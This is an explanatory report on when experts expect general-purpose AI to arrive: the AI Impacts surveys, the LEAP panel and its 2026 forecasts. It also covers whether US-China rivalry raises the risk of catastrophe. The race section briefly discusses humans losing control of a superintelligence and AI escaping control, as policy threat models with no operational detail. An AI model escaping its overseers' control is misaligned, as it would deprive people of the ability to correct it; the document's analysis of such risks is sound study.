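# When general-purpose AI might arrive, and whether great-power rivalry makes bad outcomes more likely: what experts say

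## What experts are asked, and what the race claim says

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Older AI systems mostly did one job, such as playing Go or reading mammograms. A general system would handle law, engineering and biology, and companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build one. Researchers have asked experts when AGI might arrive since at least 2012, and the answers range from the following year to the next century.

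A second debate is about the rivalry between the United States and China, which lead the field and which many officials and executives describe as racing. Some scholars think such a race makes a catastrophe more likely, while others think losing it would itself be catastrophic. The two debates are connected because few governments would race to build a technology they didn't expect until 2150.

### One term, several thresholds

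AGI has no agreed definition. Two decades ago, a survey of the technical literature had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), and the large laboratories now each use a working definition that suits their own plans. At Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use "AGI" for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set a much higher bar: a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Under a loose enough definition, AGI may already exist. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested this on the grounds that the company's model Claude writes code about as well as its top engineers, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026).

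*Superintelligence* (often ASI) usually means AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

People who run surveys have to define general-purpose AI more exactly, and three of their thresholds matter most. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked published AI researchers about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and *full automation of labour*, which concerns occupations. The third threshold comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of specialists and forecasters, and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and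 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Threshold | What machines must do | Standard of comparison | Cost | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, unaided | Human workers | Lower than a human's | Included |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation, unaided | Human workers | Lower than a human's | Included |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A professional at the 90th percentile, as of 2025 | Up to five times a human's | Excluded |

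An AI lawyer that cost four times as much as a human one would pass LEAP's cost test and fail the other two. The same would be true of a world with highly capable software but no robot that could wire a house. The table also doesn't show that Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so a machine counts once somebody could build it. LEAP's definition, by contrast, requires a commercial product. Its panellists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, so they are partly predicting their own future opinions.

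Averaging dates across surveys therefore makes no sense. Respondents to a single 2023 survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, although the two sound like nearly the same event. The midpoint, around 2081, is not a forecast for either one.

The same label can also have different definitions. In an earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, "HLMI" meant a machine able to do most professions as well as a typical human, a definition that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists under that name. Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI is far stricter, so comparing the old poll with the new surveys would mix a change of opinion with a change of question. The forecasting site Metaculus has its own four-part definition. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours argues that this definition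 is too strict because it includes robotics, but also too lax because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### How to read a forecast

Suppose three people forecast when machines will be able to do some particular job. The names and numbers are invented.

| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2029 | 2035 | 2060 |
| Ben | 2032 | 2045 | 2090 |
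| Chloe | 2045 | 2080 | 2150 |

Ana's *median* is 2035, the year by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not. She gives a one in ten chance that it happens by 2029 and a one in ten chance that it still hasn't happened by 2060. A newspaper would probably report that Ana "predicts 2035", which is much stronger than what she believes. A government that wanted to be ready in time might care more about 2029 than 2035.

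The group's median forecast is 2045, the middle of the three medians. The mean is 2053, because Chloe's late date raises it. Grace and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then average the curves. In 2045 Ana's curve might be at 75%, Ben's at 50% and Chloe's at 10%. The average is 45%, so the averaged curve reaches 50% slightly after 2045.

The uncertainty here includes both the width of each person's own range and the distance between different people's forecasts, such as Ana's and Chloe's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts. A narrow confidence band around a survey's average is a poor guide to either, because the band can be narrow simply because many people replied.

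Answers also depend on whether the surveyor names a probability and asks for the year, or names a year and asks for the probability. They tend to imply later dates when the surveyor names the year. Grace and colleagues do not know which method is more accurate, so they use both and weight them equally.

Some forecasts assume that the machines will arrive by a certain date. Suppose Ben's row in the table, which gives a 50% chance by 2045, assumes arrival before 2100, and he is only 80% sure of that. His overall probability for 2045 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. He reaches even odds some years later, when the conditional figure is 62.5% (since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). LEAP's question about AGI has this form, so quoting its median year without the condition makes the panel sound more confident of an early arrival than it is.

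### Who counts as an expert

The choice of respondents can affect a survey's results. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 29 were among the hundred most-cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI and presumably thought AGI was at least possible. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports these figures and describes a later survey of AI and robotics specialists at large, who were conjectured to be more cautious.

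Published researchers understand the technology, and a broad sample of them includes people with no stake in AGI. But forecasting is a different skill, as Grace and colleagues warn. Heads and staff of AI companies see models months before the public does, but they also have money to raise and products to sell. 80,000 Hours judges that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress but still too optimistic. Safety specialists, who study how advanced AI could escape control or do great harm, have often thought about these questions the longest. Many of them presumably chose the field because they already took the danger seriously, which is the same problem as with the conference.

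*Superforecasters* are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Those records mostly cover near-term political and economic events, and nobody knows whether the skill carries over to forecasting an unprecedented machine several decades away.

Foreign-policy scholars know about arms races and deterrence, but they seldom appear in surveys about when AGI might arrive, and until recently they had written little about AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that their field has concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow military and other single-purpose AI. The people best placed to judge when AGI might arrive are therefore largely a different group from those best placed to judge how rival states would respond, and readers should be equally cautious about either group's opinions on the other's subject.

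### The race claim and its four routes to harm

The race claim is that rivalry between great powers, above all the United States and China, makes a catastrophic or poor outcome from advanced AI more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing if it makes decisions about the most advanced AI mainly because it wants to reach AGI before others do. Such an actor avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's.

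According to critics of racing, the case for it rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; sole control of it would confer a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit world domination; national security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other state is already racing or likely to start. The critics often grant most of these assumptions for the sake of argument and reply that a race would also endanger the state that enters it, in four ways.

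Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a hurried developer tests less and takes time and people away from *alignment*, the work of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models this trade-off mathematically. Even a careful government might take this risk, as Katzke and Futerman illustrate in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. A Chinese superintelligence would lead to either the same loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If Washington considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build its own.

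**War.** A state that expects to lose the race might attack first. A superintelligence that could locate submarines and stop missiles would remove a rival's nuclear deterrent, which gives the rival a reason to strike data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman add that the leader faces a dilemma, because it loses its lead if spies can steal its work, but preventing theft makes an attack more attractive. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that any state would attack, since officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading states have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would grow if one side's systems were visibly in an *intelligence explosion*, with AI improving AI at an accelerating pace, and they worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

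Racing makes agreement harder because racing states keep secrets, which makes it harder for them to check each other's promises or work together on safety. How much this matters depends on the structure of the contest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence threatens its own builder so badly that the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would. On that view, the race is driven mostly by suspicion, which a good inspection system could relieve.

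The winner of the race might gain unchecked power over every other country. Within the winning country, the company, official or agency in control of the system would have the same advantage over its fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, even in a democracy that had raced to protect democracy.

All of this is argument from premises, and the three papers are less independent than they look, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote one together and another, from 2026, with Rendall. Of the four routes, war and unchecked power both depend heavily on the decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman concede that rivals can keep rough military parity if AI instead spreads gradually through economies, as industrial machinery did. Both dangers would then shrink, but the temptation to skimp on testing would remain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,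 argues instead that a comfortable American lead would allow time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues answer that this assumes a government that would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of one in the current Trump administration.

### States and companies

"The AI race" can mean a contest between the United States and China or one between companies, and writers switch between the two meanings. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the race to AGI as, in practice, one between mostly American companies, and the story of a contest with China as largely a Western one. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government, despite its talk of winning, has let Nvidia sell its powerful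 H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

States still matter in the AI race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) grants that companies currently have the strongest drive to build powerful AI in the United States, but notes that the government already buys it for military use from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that an adversary could believe these ties are closer than they are. That mistake could be enough to start a war. Fear of China also loosens the rules under which the companies compete. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians of both parties want any regulation of AI to preserve the country's ability to outcompete China. Commercial rivalry alone could lead companies to rush testing, but only states would turn a lost lead into a military attack.

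### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest AI systems now do work that would be exceptional for a human specialist. Genewein and colleagues report that OpenAI's AI solved a famous open problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. It also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. In their other examples, AI helped move a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could let an ordinary user take over a machine. They also cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about thirteenfold a year. Progress is uneven, though. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that show a speed-up are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer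 can check the answer, and work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Robotics also lags, according to 80,000 Hours, so AI could reach LEAP's threshold, which leaves out physical work, well before HLMI.

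## The AI Impacts surveys of published researchers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, asked about 550 people when high-level machine intelligence would exist. They coined the term because existing ones would have tied the poll to a particular camp. Their definition was the looser one, covering most professions at the level of a typical human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the 170 people who replied gave even odds by about 2040 to 2050 and put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result for humanity at about one in three.

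The one-in-three figure depends heavily on who replied. People who had attended conferences on AGI or on the philosophy of AI put the chance of a bad outcome at 35% or 36% on average, depending on the conference. The average was 19% among members of a Greek association of AI researchers and 21% among the most-cited authors in the field. The conference-goers, who knew the organisers, accounted for 115 of the 170 replies, while only one in ten of the Greek researchers answered. A different mix of respondents could easily have produced a figure of about one in five.

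AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, invited researchers to take its survey based on where they had published. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with mostly identical questions. The results are the best record of what AI researchers believed before 2025, though not of what they believe now.

### Who received the survey

The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 researchers who had published at the previous year's NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 responded. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, found about 20,000 email addresses, and offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised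 the response rate.

The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about catastrophe would have no special reason to reply. The team also looked up public information on people who hadn't replied. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, researchers working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. The 2016 respondents had also spent less time in the field than non-respondents, 8.6 years compared with 11.1. The surveys therefore lean towards academics and junior researchers. The shortage of industry researchers may affect the forecast dates, since some of them see new models before anyone else.

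The 2016 sample covered machine-learning researchers and left out much of the rest of AI, but this seems to have made little difference. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* reports median dates of 2061 for AI specialists and 2065 for roboticists, close to the machine-learning researchers' answer.

Respondents to the HLMI question also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A war that destroyed chip factories would presumably break that assumption, so the forecasts leave out some of the delays that a great-power conflict might cause.

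### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team then looked for the gamma curve that came closest to those three points. Write F(t) for the probability that the curve assigns to arrival within t years. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale, and the team chose them to make this sum as small as possible:

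(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁ is the probability that the respondent gave for t₁ years, and so on. The published dates come from the average of these curves.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, and the fit distorts some answers. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the example of a respondent who put the chance at 90% within 150 years and whose fitted curve puts it at 99.98%. But when he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three points exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

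The method of combining the curves matters more. Averaging probabilities gives weight to people who think such AI may never arrive, and their answers keep the group's curve low for centuries. Taking the median probability in each year removes most of their influence. Averaging the years would be useless, because the 2023 team recorded "never" as 100 million years, and a few such answers would dominate the average.

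### The medians from 2016 to 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of HLMI by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Even odds of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Even odds of full automation of labour by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the date for HLMI moved by a single year. It then moved by thirteen years in little more than one. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and the obvious explanation is that researchers had seen what it could do. The wider pool of invitees doesn't account for the change, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave almost the same date as the rest. (The LEAP panel's later median of 2050 looks similar, but its threshold leaves out physical work.)

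A separate team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), wrote to 2,652 conference authors in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*, received 524 responses and could use 296 of them for the forecasts. They asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas AI Impacts had required every task. This lower bar should be reached sooner, but the respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060, two years later than the date that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the 2016 answers with their own method.

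Perhaps researchers had become more cautious by 2019. Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had answered in 2016 about the original definition again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the predicted date moved from 2062 to 2076, although in so small a group that shift could be due to chance. The other possibility is that respondents pay little attention to the exact threshold and answer a vaguer question about human-level AI. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of the 2019 data directly with its own, because of the rewording.

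Forecasts also differed by where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with first degrees from China expected HLMI in 28 years, compared with 76 years for those with first degrees from the United States. A first degree is a rough guide to nationality and a worse one to where somebody now works, so we can infer little from this about the two countries' laboratories. By 2023 the gap had shrunk, and respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else.

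### Why 2047 and 2116 don't fit together

The 2023 respondents put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI, although it should arrive no later than HLMI, or at most shortly after it. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what job would be left for a human. The exceptions are jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as the survey's example of jury service, but respondents were told to ignore these.

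Chance differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap between the two forecasts. The team assigned the questions at random, so the people who forecast the end of human occupations should have held much the same views, on average, as those who forecast HLMI. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it.

They do point to differences between the questions. Only the people who forecast HLMI had to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task"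 in the abstract. The jobs respondents named were most often in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced fastest.

Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* offers a blunter explanation, that most of these researchers had no settled opinion. They build vision programs or robot arms, and may never have considered when machines will do everything. People in that position make up an answer on the spot, and small changes in wording can change it a lot. He compares this to a 2010 poll in which more people supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals".

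### Naming the year or naming the odds

Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and the two groups' answers differed widely.

In 2023, respondents asked for a year gave a median of 20 years for even odds of HLMI. Those asked for a probability gave a median of 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. After curve-fitting, the two versions of the question imply even odds in 17 and 34 years, or about 2040 and 2057. The published estimate of 2047 combines the two. Zhang and colleagues found a question-framing effect of similar size in 2019.

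So a change of wording can move the date by 17 years, or by 69 if the question is about jobs. Both are larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The surveys are still much better evidence that opinion has moved than of what date researchers expect, because the team used the same wording in both years and any distortion should push both sets of answers in the same direction. Even the 2023 respondents who got the wording that produces later dates expected HLMI sooner (34 years) than the whole sample had in 2022 (37 years).

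### A range instead of a date

Adamczewski thinks the 2023 result should never have been circulated as a single year. He recommends saying that researchers see a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. His first row below reproduces the original method for tasks. His second does the same for occupations and gives a date slightly earlier than the published 2116.

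| | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

A single median doesn't show how unsure the respondents were or how much they disagreed. For 2048, a quarter gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. On occupations, respondents nearly split into two groups, with one large cluster giving probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another giving probabilities near 100%.

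He merges tasks and occupations because readers given two numbers will pick one. He looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. Anyone who has seen "2047" in print has probably seen only the date for tasks.

Adamczewski's advice to give a range is sound, but his particular range looks more certain than the answers behind it. His merged 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 80% date in either of the other rows, although a combined date would normally fall between them. This happened because he also switched from averaging the probabilities to taking their median, which gives less weight to people who expect automation very late or never. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

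### The five per cent

The team also asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist one day and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 2% in Zhang and colleagues' survey.

In 2023 each respondent also got one of three more direct questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results:

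| Probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| From human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| From future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents rated loss of control of AI ending humanity as more likely than AI advances of any kind doing so. This is a common error, since the first is one of the ways the second could happen. They made it perhaps because a specific story is easier to believe than an abstract category.

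In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About 35% of all respondents would have felt most hopeful for humanity if AI progress slowed down over the next five years, and 38% if it sped up. Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so their answers don't show whether they would want their own country to slow down alone.

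Newspapers reported the result as a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and some researchers objected. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them take the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from backers of effective altruism,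 a movement that has campaigned on the dangers of AI.

Dietterich is right about the assumption in the five-outcome question. The three direct questions don't contain it, however, and their medians are no lower.

Grace published a long reply to such criticisms in October 2025. Much of AI Impacts' *FAQ* deals with whether worried people were more likely to answer. About 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because extinction came up. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the question, the true median would be at what is now the 45th percentile, where the answer is still 5%. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about it.

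In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, as Dietterich may have done. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the share of respondents giving at least 5% would fall only from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. The views of the roughly 15,000 other people who never opened the survey are unknown. Grace points out that the 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey of this size, but that only means that other surveys have the same problem.

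Grace argues that such guesses are worth collecting because governments bet on the future of AI whatever they decide, and informed guesses are better than unstated ones. The surveys also disproved an earlier claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it. She concedes that the answers are not reliable forecasts, and that it's unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind when the wording also covered "disempowerment". Although the surveys are good evidence that thousands of researchers took the danger seriously, they are poor evidence that its probability is 5%.

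### How the dated predictions fared

The team also asked about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or winning at poker. Some of the predicted dates have passed, so those forecasts can already be checked, unlike the one for 2047.

Alexander graded 32 of them in 2023. The 2016 respondents did well. Six milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only one fell outside the range that respondents had thought 90% likely, because they had been too confident that AI would soon beat people at the video game Angry Birds. He was especially impressed that they had predicted passable high-school essays for 2023, the year he judged that AI could write them. But the match depends on which of their answers one uses. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers in 2017, the forecast was 2026.

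The 2022 respondents answered the same questions and did badly. By the time Alexander graded their forecasts, nine milestones had been reached, all earlier than predicted. That alone is weak evidence, because the earliest median date was 2024 and no milestone could yet have been late, but respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Some had been reached before the survey. An AI beat champion poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones within months of the survey, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

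Alexander suspects that the earlier success was partly luck. He thinks people say "five or ten years" when they mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless, regardless of the year in which they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical forecast date did slip by three years, about half the time that had passed. Respondents who habitually answer "seven years" will be right if they are surveyed seven years before the event, but wrong if they are surveyed again just before it.

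The largest forecasting error so far is in mathematics. In 2023 the team added a milestone for solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Respondents expected AI to reach it around the middle of the century, about twenty years after they expected an AI to write a bestselling novel. Genewein and colleagues report that OpenAI's AI has since solved a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. For physical work, forecasts have been too early. The 2016 respondents expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but Alexander found that none could do so in 2023. HLMI requires both kinds of work, so the mathematics result alone doesn't show that the 2047 forecast is too late.

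AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had not posted them on its blog by May 2026. People who cite 2047 as the view of AI researchers are therefore citing opinions from October 2023.

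## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a standing panel of AI experts. The institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts who answer a new set of questions, or "wave", every month. Many of the questions have deadlines within a year or two, so the institute can find out who forecasts well. It can also ask the same people an old question again to see whether they have changed their minds. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers, but mostly different people each time, and about dates so distant that nobody can yet say who was right.

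Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and these explanations came to 1.7 million words in the first three waves. Readers can therefore see what the panellists disagree about, whereas Grace and colleagues could only guess why their respondents put two similar events 69 years apart.

### Who is on the panel

The institute's launch post of November 2025, *Introducing LEAP*, divides the experts into four groups.

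| Group | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 119 | Staff of think tanks and similar bodies, such as RAND, Brookings and AI Now |
| Computer science | 76 | 41 professors; the rest are mostly early-career or non-tenure-track researchers |
| AI industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economics | 68 | 54 professors |

Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer alongside the experts. The institute weights the public's answers to match the national population, but it recruited most of the public group from especially engaged participants in earlier research, who probably follow the news more closely than most Americans.

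The institute chose its experts, whereas AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had published in certain places, so the panel's views can't be taken as those of a whole profession. But the panel includes people from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, which study international security as well as AI. People from such organizations are rare in surveys about AGI.

Expertise made little difference to the forecasts in the first three waves. The institute compared the four groups two at a time on questions about the pace of AI, and 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concludes in its launch post that there is no sign of the supposed split between sceptical economists and enthusiastic AI company staff. The evidence about company staff is weak, because about three-quarters of the industry group work outside the five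 leading companies.

Superforecasters gave much the same answers as the experts on 69% of questions and expected less progress on 26%. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71%.

### What the panel's 2050 means

The institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its two-part definition, set out earlier, requires a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all their non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as they do. (A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the test more strictly, as beating "top human performance" on most such tasks.)

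Panellists then estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Panellists also forecast the year this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 therefore assumes that the panel will agree at some point this century. To remove that assumption, we can multiply each conditional probability by 0.8, as with Ben's invented forecast earlier:

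| By the end of | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, that happens in 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives a 40% chance by 2047.

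This is an illustration, not the panel's own forecast, because multiplying two group medians doesn't always give the group's median for the combined probability. Suppose three panellists put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it happens by 2050, if it happens before 2100, at 50%, 20% and 90% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, the same as the real panel's. But their overall probabilities for 2050 are 30%, 16% and about 86%, so the median is 30%, not the 40% that comes from multiplying the two medians. An exact answer would require each panellist's own pair of forecasts.

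Panellists may expect AGI itself to arrive even earlier than the late 2050s. They forecast when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and experts could argue for years about a system that already met the definition. Some of the missing 20% may also come from people who expect such a system before 2100 but doubt that the panel would ever recognise it.

This may help to explain why LEAP's panellists did not give an earlier date than the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, who gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The panellists' date should have been earlier, because LEAP's threshold is easier in most respects and they answered after more than two further years of rapid progress. The two groups also contain different people, and the AI Impacts surveys showed that a change of wording alone can move such a date by decades.

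### How far opinion has moved since 2025

Wave 8 also repeated a question about how much AI will matter by 2040, first asked in Wave 1 in the summer of 2025. Panellists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a change as large as the rise of humans.

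| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The Forecasting Research Institute compared only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters, so these shifts show people changing their minds. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts. The level superforecasters most often chose as the likeliest outcome was "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" by 2026.

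The revision is still small. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The summary of Wave 8 doesn't give an earlier AGI forecast that uses the same definition, so we can't tell from the rise in expected impact how far the panel's AGI date has moved, if at all.

### Forecasts that have come due

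During Wave 8, panellists also forecast the *time horizon* reported by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models. This is the length of software task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3.

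On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared the forecasts he made as a panellist with what happened. He had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in late October he thought that was on track.

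The panel's longer forecast of the same measure now looks far too cautious. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings. The experts' forecast therefore implies about three years per doubling, even though the record had just doubled during the three-week survey.

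The panel had already made a similar mistake about programming. In Wave 4 (November and December 2025), the institute asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, because AI that programs well might speed up AI research itself. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. But Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which is also far above the 2026 forecast.

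AI's progress in mathematics surprised the panel most. In 2025, 23% of experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Todd, who was more optimistic than most panellists, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the best score in September 2026 was already 94%.

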